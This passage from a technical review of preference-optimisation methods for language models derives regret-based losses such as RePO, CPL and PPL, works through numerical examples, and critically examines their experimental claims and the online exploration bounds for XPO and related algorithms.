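V_opt(s) − Q_μ(s, a) = [ V_opt(s) − Q_opt(s, a) ] + [ Q_opt(s, a) − Q_μ(s, a) ]

The first bracket is −β log[ π_opt(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ], by the identity above. The second is the value lost by generating the rest of the response with the behaviour policy instead of the optimal policy.

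To find the size of that loss, suppose the behaviour policy picks only the next token and the optimal policy then takes over. Averaging over the tokens that μ might pick, this plan is worth

E[ Q_opt(s, a) ] − β KL( μ ‖ π_ref )
= V_opt(s) + β E[ log( π_opt / π_ref ) − log( μ / π_ref ) ]
= V_opt(s) − β KL( μ ‖ π_opt )

The reference policy cancels. Letting μ choose one token costs exactly β times the KL divergence from μ to the optimal policy in that state. Every further token that μ chooses adds a cost of the same form, so the total is

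Q_opt(s, a) − Q_μ(s, a) = β KL_seq(s, a)

KL_seq(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^l KL( μ ‖ π_opt ) at the state l steps later ], summed over l = 1, 2, …

Here γ is the discount factor, and the average is over the ways μ might continue after action a. KL_seq is the sequential KL divergence. Suppose two tokens remain, with two candidates at each position. μ gives each candidate a probability of 0.5, while the optimal policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51 at each position, so KL_seq is 1.02 without discounting. Cho and colleagues proved the result for the entropy bonus and named it the Policy Deviation Theorem.

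Adding the two parts gives RePO's formula:

regret(s, a) = −β ( log[ π_opt(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] − KL_seq(s, a) )

Regret in this sense can be negative. If the optimal policy gives a token a higher probability than the reference policy does, the first part is below zero, because V_opt(s) includes the KL penalty for raising that probability and Q_μ(s, a) does not. A negative value therefore does not mean that the token was better than optimal.

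The loss replaces π_opt with π_θ and puts negative regret into the logistic function:

L = −log σ( β Σ ( log[ π_θ / π_ref ] − KL_seq ) for the preferred response − the same sum for the rejected response )

Minimising this loss raises the log ratios of the preferred response's tokens and lowers those of the rejected response's tokens, as DPO does. It also moves π_θ towards the policy that generated the preferred response and away from the policy that generated the rejected one.

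### Invariance to the reward shift

Many reward functions have the same optimal policy. For any function b(s) that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r(s, a) = β log[ π_opt(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] + b(s) − γ E[ b(s′) ]

makes π_opt optimal, where s′ is the next state. Suppose there is no discounting and we raise b by 5 at one point halfway through a response. The reward for reaching that point falls by 5, and the reward for leaving it rises by 5. A complete response keeps the same total, but the partial return of a response that stops at that point falls by 5.

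Regret does not depend on b. Under this reward, V_opt(s) equals b(s), and Q_μ(s, a) equals b(s) plus terms that contain only policies, so b(s) cancels when we subtract one from the other. Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage over maximising reward. They argue that when data are limited, the choice of b can affect how cautiously a model behaves outside its training data, and that reward-based methods need an extra convention to determine b.

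The invariance argument is reasonable for reward models fitted to partial responses, but it does not show an advantage over DPO on ordinary preference pairs. When we sum the rewards over a complete response, each intermediate b is added once and subtracted once. Only the prompt's b(x) remains, and it cancels in the comparison because both responses share it. The optimal advantage does not depend on b either, so invariance gives no reason to prefer RePO's score to CPL's.

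### The estimator and a worked pair

Computing KL_seq exactly would mean sampling many continuations from the behaviour policy at every token. Kim and colleagues use the observed response as the only sampled continuation, drop the discount, and average over the remaining tokens instead of adding them up. For token t of a response with T tokens, the estimate is

regret_t ≈ −β ( log[ π_θ(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) ] + (1/(T − t)) Σ log[ π_θ(y_k) / μ(y_k) ] ), summed over k = t + 1 to T

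Every probability is conditional on the prompt and the text before that token. The second term, the look-ahead term, has a plus sign because log(π_θ/μ) is the negative of log(μ/π_θ), the quantity that a KL divergence averages. The last token has no look-ahead term because nothing follows it.

Averaging keeps the look-ahead terms on a similar scale throughout the response, but it also changes the objective. With 100 tokens left, the averaged term is a hundredth of the undiscounted sum that the derivation requires. The loss that developers minimise is therefore only loosely related to the regret in the theory.

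The following example uses invented probabilities for two responses of three tokens each, with β = 1. The estimator does not use μ's probability for the first token of each response, so the table omits it.

| Response | Token | π_θ | π_ref | μ | log(π_θ/π_ref) | Look-ahead term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | 0.223 | −0.235 |
| Preferred | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0 |
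| Preferred | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | none |
| Rejected | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | – | −0.223 | 0.347 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.223 | 0.693 |
| Rejected | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | none |

For the first token of the preferred response, the look-ahead term is the average of log(0.5/0.8) = −0.470 and log(0.8/0.8) = 0, which is −0.235. Adding the last two columns gives a negative regret of 0.21 for the preferred response and 0.59 for the rejected one. The margin is −0.38, so the predicted probability that a judge chooses the preferred response is σ(−0.38) = 0.41 and the loss is 0.90.

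The log ratios alone rank this pair correctly. Adding the look-ahead terms reverses the ranking because the model in training differs from the models that generated the responses. It gives the rejected response's last token twice the probability that the generating model gave it, and it gives the preferred response's second token a lower probability than the generating model did.

### When the behaviour policy is unknown

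RePO needs the probability that the behaviour policy assigned to each token. Kim and colleagues recorded these probabilities when generating their data, but most existing datasets do not include them. Recomputing them requires the model that wrote the responses, which may be too large to load or may tokenise text differently from the model being trained.

RePO_det is intended for such cases and assumes that a deterministic policy wrote each response. Such a policy gives probability 1 to every observed token, so log μ is zero and the look-ahead term becomes the average of log π_θ over the later tokens. In the worked pair, the negative regrets become −0.24 and −1.67. The margin is 1.44, the predicted probability is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21.

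RePO_det assumes a deterministic author, which is unrealistic because language models usually sample their responses. In the estimator, this assumption affects only how strongly a given pair pushes the token probabilities, not the direction of the push. Training cannot change the behaviour policy's probabilities, so for any given pair RePO's margin is RePO_det's margin plus a constant, which is −1.82 here. The size of the push is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.59 for RePO and 0.19 for RePO_det, so RePO updates the model about three times as strongly on this pair.

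In the derivation, the behaviour policy μ determines which continuations enter the average. When only the observed continuation is available, knowing μ changes only how much each pair counts. Apart from this weighting, the look-ahead term for a preferred response resembles supervised fine-tuning, since it raises the probability of the response's later tokens. Those tokens enter several averages and so carry extra weight, which may affect response length.

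### How RePO reduces to DPO

If we treat a whole response y as a single step, T is 1, there is no look-ahead term, and the estimated regret is −β log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. Putting negative regret into the logistic function then gives the DPO loss. Keeping the tokens separate but dropping the look-ahead term gives the same result, because the token log ratios add up to the log ratio for the whole response. In the worked pair, the DPO margin is 0.446 + 0.446 = 0.89, the predicted probability is 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. At a given β, DPO's loss and RePO's differ only because of the look-ahead term.

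The term also vanishes if μ equals π_θ. Kim and colleagues therefore say that DPO implicitly assumes that the model in training wrote the responses, which is false for data collected from other models. But DPO's derivation assumes only that labels follow the reward of the complete response, and in that case the loss is valid for pairs from any source. DPO needs the assumption about who wrote the responses only if we accept RePO's account of the labels.

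Cho and colleagues state that PPL also reduces to DPO when the reference policy produced the data. RePO's estimator does not reproduce this result exactly. Setting μ equal to π_ref turns the look-ahead terms into averages of DPO's log ratios, so the later ratios count more than once. In the worked pair, the margin would be 1.12 instead of 0.89.

Anyone implementing RePO should also check the sign of the regret term. Kim and colleagues write the preference probability as σ of the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, but later define the score as the estimated regret. Taken literally, these formulas would train a model to prefer higher regret. The full losses in their appendix correctly use negative regret. Their project page has another sign error, in an equation that sets negative regret equal to V_opt − Q_μ, which is positive regret. In a correct implementation,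 raising the probability of the preferred response's tokens lowers the loss.

### Random transitions and the case for text

Cho and colleagues designed PPL for environments with random transitions, where the same action can lead to different states. A robot may grip an object correctly and still drop it, so a bad outcome may be due to chance or to a bad policy. In text generation, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same next text, so this ambiguity does not arise.

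Kim and colleagues accept this in their comparison with PPL, where they write that likelihood mismatch from uncertain transitions does not arise in language-model reasoning. Yet in their main derivation they cite the same mismatch as a reason DPO learns poorly from other models' data. The two statements seem inconsistent. PPL's original argument could apply to conversations or to models that use tools, where a user's reply or a search result is unpredictable, but the pairs in their experiments are single responses to single prompts.

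They respond to this problem by justifying regret on two other grounds. One is the psychological argument from the previous section, which is weakest for finished responses. The other is an inequality about unfinished responses. Under this inequality, when a response ends in an accepted answer, the regret of its final token is no greater than the expected regret at any earlier point. If this holds, the loss would favour complete solutions over truncated ones without any training pairs that teach this. The inequality assumes that the behaviour policy is at least as close to the optimal policy as to the reference policy, meaning KL(μ ‖ π_opt) ≤ KL(μ ‖ π_ref).

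The published proof contains a sign error. The expected regret at an earlier point works out as

β [ KL( μ ‖ π_opt ) − KL( μ ‖ π_ref ) ] + β E[ KL_seq ]

Under the stated assumption the first part is zero or negative, but the proof treats it as positive. The inequality can fail even for a two-token response. Suppose the behaviour policy is optimal and gives two candidate first tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both policies then give the same second token probability 1, and the answer is accepted. The regret at the final token is 0. The expected regret at the first token is −1.76β, because KL(μ ‖ π_ref) is 1.76 and the other terms are zero. The inequality would therefore require 0 ≤ −1.76β.

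The inequality holds if the behaviour policy is at least as close to the reference policy as to the optimal one, or if KL_seq is large enough to make up the difference. Kim and colleagues do not show that either condition is typical of their data, so their claim that RePO needs fewer labels must rest on experiments.

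## Checking the claim that regret objectives need fewer labels

Showing that a method needs fewer labels requires learning curves, which plot each method's quality against the number of training labels. A comparison on a single dataset gives only one point on each curve. Suppose method A scores 80% and method B scores 77% after training on 60,000 labels. If B would reach 80% with 90,000 labels, A needs a third fewer labels. If B has already levelled off, more labels would not close the gap, so A is better but does not save labels in any useful sense. B might also be ahead at 5,000 labels, which matters to a developer who can't afford more.

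Knox and colleagues produced something like this curve for their delivery game, where regret led to near-optimal driving more often when labels were scarce. The saving in labels is real, but the game is a small grid world. The later experiments use neural networks and much more data, and few of them vary the number of labels.

### Results in simulated robotics

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. They recorded policies that succeeded about half the time and sampled 64-step segments from the recordings. To label the segments, they estimated regret with a separate controller trained to a 100% success rate. They mainly compared CPL with P-IQL, which fits a reward function to the labels and then uses reinforcement learning on the recorded data to find a policy.

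With 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. It did even better on a "dense" dataset that had only 2,500 segments but a label for every possible pair. When the policies used camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks with the sparser labels, while CPL led on four tasks with the dense labels.

The dense dataset has few segments but about 3.1 million comparisons. A human would need to make roughly 25,000 comparisons to produce the same ranking, even if they never contradicted themselves.

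These results also provide little evidence on whether regret explains the labels better than reward does. P-IQL assumes that labels follow partial return, but these labels followed regret, so the "reward" it learned approximated the optimal advantage. Both methods therefore learned from the same quantity, and the experiment compared two ways of turning it into a policy. CPL trained faster when learning from images, taking 10.2 hours against P-IQL's 16.5, but that saves computation rather than labels.

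Hejna and colleagues varied the number of labels in one set of experiments, fixing the data at 5,000 segments and increasing the number of comparisons per segment. CPL improved on every task except one, whereas P-IQL changed less and sometimes got worse. They traced P-IQL's decline to its reward model, which had stopped fitting the labels well. On the door-opening task, the reward model's loss was near zero with 2 comparisons per segment but about 0.16 with 16. They had tuned every method at 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings. The curves suggest that CPL makes good use of extra comparisons without retuning, but they don't show that it needs fewer labels.

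They also tried CPL with human labels on recordings of two simulated walking robots, called Hopper and Walker. The table shows the average scores.

| Recordings | Human labels | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert | 100 | 88.6 | 109.1 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 100 | 99.9 | 109.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 500 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
| Walker, replay | 500 | 71.6 | 48.3 |

CPL's good result with 100 labels is encouraging, but the rows with 100 and 500 labels use different recordings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adding labels. Hejna and colleagues also gave CPL many more pairs, labelled by a model they had trained to predict the human's choices. They suggest that CPL did badly on the Walker replay data because the labels came from one person following a preplanned rule, which may not have matched regret. If so, CPL's efficiency depends on how the judge decides,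 as one would expect from the derivation.

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the same six MetaWorld tasks. They labelled segments by estimated regret and used data either from one policy or from a mixture of policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks. Supervised fine-tuning here means imitating the preferred segments and ignoring the rejected ones.

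| Data | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense labels | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One policy, sparse labels | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed policies, dense labels | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, sparse labels | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL has the best average in every row, but P-IQL scored higher in 10 of the 24 comparisons on individual tasks. CPL, which is also a regret objective under the Knox definition, did well in its own paper but worse than imitation in every row here. Cho and colleagues attribute the gap between PPL and CPL to the missing policy labels. But they also generated the preference labels differently and note that theirs may be noisier than CPL's, so it is hard to say how much of CPL's drop comes from its assumption about the data.

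PPL did better with sparse labels than with dense ones. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of behaviour in the sparse data, rather than to PPL needing fewer labels. P-IQL improved in the same way, so the effect is not specific to regret.

The evidence for recording the behaviour policy is better. When Cho and colleagues replaced the true policy labels with the assumption that each policy was deterministic, performance fell slightly on data from one policy and substantially on data from several policies.

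### RePO's mathematics results

Kim and colleagues tested RePO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, two small open language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. One experiment used about 16,000 pairs of chat responses, but it measured win rates, which can depend on response length. The mathematics experiment gives a cleaner measure of quality because each problem has a correct answer.

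The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. For each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions and a program checked the answers. Kim and colleagues discarded problems on which all eight solutions were right or all eight were wrong. For each remaining problem, they took up to two correct and two incorrect solutions and paired each correct one with each incorrect one.

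The paper's main text gives the total as about 69,000 pairs, but its appendix gives 63,000. Two correct and two incorrect solutions to one problem make four pairs, so neither figure counts independent labels. All the solutions also came from one model, so the experiment does not cover the mixed data on which policy labels helped PPL most.

The researchers trained every method on the full dataset. The baselines included DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from labels that mark single responses as good or bad. KTO scores a response by the same log ratio as DPO and does not account for regret or the behaviour policy. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five rounds of sampled answers. AMC23 and Minerva are problem sets from outside the training data.

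| Model | Method | GSM8K | MATH | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | DPO | 76.09 | 48.92 | 25.00 | 15.07 |
| 1.7B | KTO | 79.42 | 53.98 | 30.00 | 16.40 |
| 1.7B | RePO | 79.33 | 52.59 | 33.00 | 20.51 |
| 1.7B | RePO_det | 79.15 | 52.25 | 30.50 | 20.00 |
| 4B | DPO | 87.66 | 56.31 | 35.50 | 24.56 |
| 4B | KTO | 91.74 | 66.69 | 43.50 | 26.76 |
| 4B | RePO | 89.37 | 63.82 | 38.00 | 21.69 |
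| 4B | RePO_det | 89.49 | 63.95 | 45.00 | 21.40 |

RePO beat DPO on every set except Minerva at 4B. It clearly beat KTO only on Minerva at 1.7B. At 4B, KTO beat RePO on all four sets, including by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH, where the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. In the main comparison, where each model always picks its most probable next token, the 4B scores on GSM8K were closer, at 90.83 for KTO and 90.60 for RePO. KTO does not use regret and does about as well as RePO or better, so RePO's lead over DPO is weak evidence that the labels reflect regret.

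The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Kim and colleagues trained each model once and sampled its answers with five random seeds, so the intervals show only how much scores vary from one round of answers to the next. Small test sets add further noise. AMC23 scores from single rounds move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems.

RePO_det did about as well as RePO, so the absence of policy probabilities made little difference here. This agrees with PPL's result on data from one policy. It is also unsurprising, because in the derivation those probabilities affect only how much weight each pair gets.

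Kim and colleagues then used the Qwen solutions to train models from another family. On Llama3.1-8B-Base, RePO_det reached 62.17 on GSM8K, against 44.50 for DPO and 61.56 for KTO. On the already fine-tuned Instruct version, RePO_det raised the MATH score from 42.22 to 46.46 but lowered GSM8K from 81.96 to 80.44, while KTO raised GSM8K to 84.61. These runs support the view that RePO_det is a usable loss when the behaviour policy is unknown and that it often beats DPO in this setup, but they don't vary the amount of data either.

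### Unequal tuning

Part of RePO's lead over DPO could come from the training settings. In the chat experiment, Kim and colleagues tuned every method, and all of them ended up with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. In the mathematics experiment, they tuned only RePO and RePO_det, which ended up with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. All the baselines used 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of RePO's rate and a fortieth of their own tuned rate on chat data.

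The stated reason for using largely uniform settings was to isolate the effect of the objective, but the settings were uniform only among the baselines. KTO matched or beat RePO despite this disadvantage, and might do even better with tuning.

RePO also uses a β of 1, while DPO uses 0.1. Leaving aside the look-ahead term, RePO's loss therefore gives much less incentive to keep moving away from the reference policy once a pair is ranked correctly. Kim and colleagues do not report a run of DPO with β = 1 and RePO's learning rate, which would have been an easy way to measure what the look-ahead term contributes.

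It is hard to predict how better tuning would change the results, because a higher learning rate might help DPO or harm it further. At 4B, DPO scored 56.66 on MATH in the main comparison, below the model's score of 61.20 before any preference training. The 63,000 preference pairs came from the same task, so the drop was probably caused by how the model was trained on them rather than by a shortage of labels.

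### Adding truncated solutions

Kim and colleagues base their sample-efficiency claim on another experiment. They say DPO needs extra data to learn a bias towards finished solutions over unfinished ones.

To test this, they took a correct solution from each of about 31,500 pairs and cut off its last 16, 32, 48, 64 or 80 tokens, including the answer. They used the truncated solution as the rejected response and the complete one as the preferred response. They then added up to about 30,000 of these pairs to the original data and measured accuracy on GSM8K. DPO's accuracy rose more or less steadily as they added pairs, while RePO's stayed nearly constant and was always higher.

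The table compares results with all of the added pairs to results with none. It also includes the DPO scores from the main comparison, which used no truncated solutions.

| Training | GSM8K, 1.7B | MATH, 1.7B | GSM8K, 4B | MATH, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.71 | 48.50 | 78.77 | 61.20 |
| DPO, main comparison | 77.33 | 53.44 | 87.87 | 56.66 |
| DPO, truncation experiment | 72.55 | 52.14 | 85.22 | 63.70 |
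| DPO with truncated solutions | 77.71 | 53.52 | 88.63 | 64.46 |
| RePO | 80.52 | 54.50 | 90.60 | 65.54 |
| RePO with truncated solutions | 80.29 | 55.26 | 90.98 | 65.46 |

The horizontal axis of this experiment's curve shows the number of truncated solutions, and every run used all the original pairs. RePO's flat line means that adding truncated solutions did not help it, perhaps because it had already learned what they could teach it or because it had reached its limit on GSM8K. To show that RePO needs fewer labels, one would have to train it on, say, 10,000 of the original pairs and find that it still scored about 80.

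The extra pairs also need no judge, because a program makes them by deleting text. A method that can do without them therefore saves no annotation.

The size of DPO's gain is doubtful too. On GSM8K at 1.7B, the truncated solutions raised its score from 72.55 to 77.71, but DPO had already scored 77.33 without them in the main comparison. If we start from that score, the gain is 0.38 points instead of 5.16. On MATH at 4B, DPO instead scored lower in the main comparison (56.66) than it did here (63.70), so one DPO run made the model worse and the other made it better. RePO's lead on that test is 8.9 points or 1.8, depending on which run we use. Kim and colleagues do not explain the differences. RePO's scores are identical in both places, so a change in testing is unlikely to be the cause. Something else about the training run seems to affect DPO's score at least as much as the truncated solutions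 do.

Extra training may also explain the gain. Going from 63,000 to 94,500 pairs means 50% more updates for the same number of passes through the data, and Kim and colleagues do not report adjusting for this. A model that learns at a tenth of RePO's rate could benefit from more updates whatever the added pairs contained. Adding the same number of ordinary pairs, or repeating existing ones, would have been a useful control.

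They also found that the truncated solutions brought DPO's token-level scores closer to RePO's, which they take as a sign that DPO was learning RePO's bias. The mean squared difference fell from 0.073 to 0.056 at 1.7B and from 0.066 to 0.054 at 4B. That is a drop of about a fifth, whereas DPO closed nearly two-thirds of its gap to RePO in GSM8K accuracy. So DPO could apparently get most of the benefit without closely matching RePO's token scores.

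### Whether regret favours complete solutions

The theoretical support for a built-in bias is the inequality from the previous section, under which regret at an accepted final answer is no greater than expected regret earlier on. This inequality can fail even when the reference policy does not favour the wrong token. Suppose β is 1 and the behaviour policy is optimal. The behaviour policy gives two possible first tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference policy gives each 0.5. Both policies give the second token a probability of 1. The regret at the end is 0 and the expected regret at the first token is −0.37, so the inequality fails even though its stated assumption holds.

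Even a correct version would not settle the matter, because the loss compares sums over whole responses and the inequality compares single tokens. A complete solution and its truncated copy share every token up to the cut. If we could compute regret exactly, those tokens would contribute the same amount to both sums and cancel. What remains is

margin = β Σ log[ π_θ / π_ref ] − β Σ KL_seq, summed over the removed tokens

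The first part is DPO's margin for the same pair. KL_seq is never negative, so for a given model and β, exact regret never gives the complete solution a larger margin than DPO does. If the log ratios of the removed tokens add up to 3 and their KL_seq values add up to 1, the margin with β = 1 is 3 for DPO and 2 for RePO.

RePO's estimator can even score the truncated solution higher than the complete one. Suppose we compare a 200-token solution with a copy missing its last 48 tokens at the start of training, when the model still equals the reference policy. All the log ratios are zero, so DPO gives each solution a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose also that the model gives each token a log-probability 0.05 lower than the model that wrote the solution did, as is typical when one model scores another's text. Every token except the last then has a look-ahead term of −0.05. With β = 1, the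 terms add up to −9.95 for the complete solution and −7.55 for the truncated one. The margin is −2.4, so RePO gives the complete solution only an 8% chance of being preferred.

If a model trained with RePO does favour complete solutions, it must have learned this during training, possibly because RePO's estimator gives later tokens more weight. Later tokens enter more of the estimator's look-ahead averages, and the last few averages cover only a few tokens, so each of those tokens counts for more. In a 200-token response, the log-probability of the first token has a total weight of 1 in the loss, the 100th has about 1.7 and the last has about 6.9. RePO's estimated margin is a DPO margin with these heavier weights on later tokens, plus a constant for each pair that training cannot change.

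In a mathematics problem, the answer comes at the end of the response. Each added pair contrasts a correct solution with a truncated copy of it. The shared tokens cancel, so under DPO the pair trains the model to raise the probability of the solution's last 16 to 80 tokens. (If the training software treats the truncated text as a finished response, the pair also teaches the model not to stop early.) This may explain why the added pairs helped DPO but not RePO, whose weights already emphasised the end of the response.

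If this explanation is right, RePO could still be a good loss for mathematics, but because of its token weights. These come largely from averaging the look-ahead terms, a step Kim and colleagues added for practical reasons. Without averaging or a discount, the last of 200 tokens would have a weight of 200.

Adding supervised training on correct solutions does not reliably produce the same benefit. Regularized Preference Optimization, a baseline that adds a supervised term to DPO, scored 69.07 on GSM8K with the 1.7B model, below DPO's 77.33, but 90.30 with the 4B model, above DPO's 87.87. However, the baseline was not tuned for this data, and its supervised term does not specifically target the end of the solution.

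The two explanations lead to different predictions. If RePO works because it estimates regret, then averaging over several sampled continuations should improve it, since a single continuation gives a noisy estimate. If it works because of its weights, DPO with other weights that favour later tokens should do about as well as RePO at the same β and learning rate.

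## Collecting labels during training: exploration and regret bounds

The regret-based objectives covered so far learn from a fixed set of preference pairs. A developer who can collect labels during training can also need fewer labels by choosing which responses the judge compares. Theorists measure performance in this setting by online regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all rounds of labelling and training. Most of the theorems below score a policy by its expected reward minus the KL penalty.

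How fast regret grows depends heavily on coverage, which is whether the data contain the responses a good policy would give. One measure is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where π is the good policy and π_ref is the reference policy that generated the data. If the good policy gives some answer half the time and the reference policy gives it once in 1,000 samples, the ratio for that answer is 500.

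### From a regret bound to a number of labels

Suppose a theorem guarantees that regret after T rounds is at most √T, with one label per round. The average shortfall is then at most √T/T = 1/√T. If a developer picks one of the T policies at random, its expected shortfall equals this average, so guaranteeing an expected shortfall of at most ε takes about 1/ε² labels. Halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed, for example from 10,000 at ε = 0.01 to 40,000 at ε = 0.005.

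If regret is at most log T instead, the average shortfall is at most (log T)/T. This bound falls to 0.01 after about 650 labels and to 0.005 after about 1,460, so halving it takes a little over twice as many labels.

The full bounds multiply these expressions by constants, which can matter more than the growth rate. The bounds are also upper limits, so a method with a smaller bound does not necessarily need fewer labels in practice.

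### How online DPO can miss a good answer

The simplest way to use DPO online is to sample both responses from the current model, label them, retrain on all the pairs collected so far and repeat. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because it does nothing to encourage the model to try unfamiliar responses.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives the good one with probability one in a million. With β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the good answer's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and so gives it 99.8% of the time. But a model that starts at the reference policy will almost always sample the bad answer twice, and the model can't learn anything from a label that compares the bad answer with itself. The good answer will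 take about 500,000 pairs to appear, on average.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this. For small β, there are problems with only two answers on which online DPO, with constant probability, stays at least 1/8 below the best policy for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The result is a worst case, and it doesn't arise when the reference policy already gives good answers fairly often.

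### Exploratory Preference Optimization

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, then sample one response from the current model and another, ỹ, from the reference policy.
2. Ask the judge which is better.
3. Add the labelled pair to all the earlier ones.
4. Train the model to minimise the total DPO loss on these pairs plus α Σ log π_θ(ỹ|x), where the sum runs over all the reference responses so far.

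After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy does best on validation data.

The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy tends to give, which leaves more probability for others. Xie and colleagues interpret this as optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning under which a learner acts on the most favourable view that its data allow. If the view is right, the learner earns a high reward, and if it is wrong, the learner gets data that correct it. The link to DPO comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy:

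V_opt(x) = r(x, y) − β log[ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

If the reward is fixed, a lower probability for a known response implies a higher value for the prompt. A model that lowers the probability of reference responses therefore behaves as if better responses exist.

In the two-answer example, the first pair almost certainly contains the bad answer twice, so the DPO loss is the same for every model. It therefore doesn't counteract the added term, which moves probability to the good answer. The model soon samples the good answer, and the judge prefers it to the reference response with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Later labels then provide an estimate of how much better it is.

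With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of the final policy is at most a constant times

(V + R) e^(2R) √( C log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T )

Here R is the range of possible rewards, V bounds the size of β times a log ratio, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C is the coverability coefficient, which measures how well the best possible data distribution covers all the candidate policies. XPO's bound depends on C rather than on the reference policy's coverage ratio. In the two-answer example, that ratio is about a million, but C is at most 2 because a distribution can give each answer half the time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many labels.

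The guarantee has several conditions:

- The candidate policies must include the best one, and their log ratios must stay within the limit set by V.
- Labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward as the score.
- An action must have a predictable result, which holds for writing a single response but not for a conversation with a user.
- Training must find the true minimum of a loss that may have many local minima.

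The theory also sets α using C and R, which nobody knows for a language model, so developers have to tune it.

The factor e^(2R) is a serious weakness. Because the shortfall falls only as 1/√T, raising R from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of labels needed for a given shortfall by at least e⁴, or about 55. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that comparing new responses with the reference policy's can waste a great many labels. In an example adapted from the paper, the reference policy nearly always gives a useless answer worth 0, while two rare answers are worth 10 and 8. The rare answers beat the useless one with probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.99966, so these comparisons barely distinguish them. A direct comparison would favour the better one with probability 0.88. If each rare answer has a reference probability of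 1 in 20,000, the paper's theorem gives at least a 1 in 64 chance that a shortfall of 0.01 or more lasts for about 11,000 rounds.

Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the judge compares better answers as both policies improve. Their regret bound grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small, and has no exponential factor. However, the proof assumes no prompts and a fixed list of possible answers, and the bound grows with the square of the list's length. The sampling rule may be useful for text, but there are too many possible responses for the bound to give a practical label count.

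### Logarithmic regret under a KL penalty

In the bounds above, the KL penalty is mainly part of the score. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can also speed up learning. For a single prompt, a policy's shortfall equals β KL(π ‖ π_opt). When the errors in the estimated rewards are small compared with β, this divergence grows with the square of the errors. Suppose the best policy gives two answers equally often and β is 1. Misjudging the difference in their rewards by 0.4 gives a shortfall of about 0.02, and misjudging it by 0.2 gives about 0.005. Estimation errors typically shrink as 1/√t after t observations, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/t and its sum over T rounds grows roughly as log T.

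Zhao and colleagues' algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of unfamiliar responses. Its regret is at most a constant times

(1/β) · d · log(N T)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d measures how often new responses can surprise the learner. The factor 1/β matters when the penalty is weak. If we ignore every other constant, (1/β) log T is smaller than √T only after about 8,000 rounds at β = 0.1, and about 2 million at β = 0.01.

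This result assumes that the learner observes a numerical reward, as when a program checks an answer. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends logarithmic regret to preference labels without the exploration bonus. Its greedy algorithm fits a reward or preference model to the labels collected so far, samples a response from the best policy for that model, and compares it with a response from the reference policy.

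This result is compatible with the failure of online DPO because its bound includes an extra factor of e^(1/β). With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps the best policy's probabilities within this factor of the reference policy's. The reference policy will therefore eventually produce every useful response, but this can take a very long time. The factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million in the two-answer example. Even in Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used β = 1 and six possible actions, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus. Their result supports skipping exploration when the penalty is strong, but not when the model has to move far from where it started.

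Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gets a stronger bound by counting only the shortfall of the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest, ignoring the other responses the policy might sample. Under this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. With a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the number of labels needed for a shortfall of ε grows only as log(1/ε).

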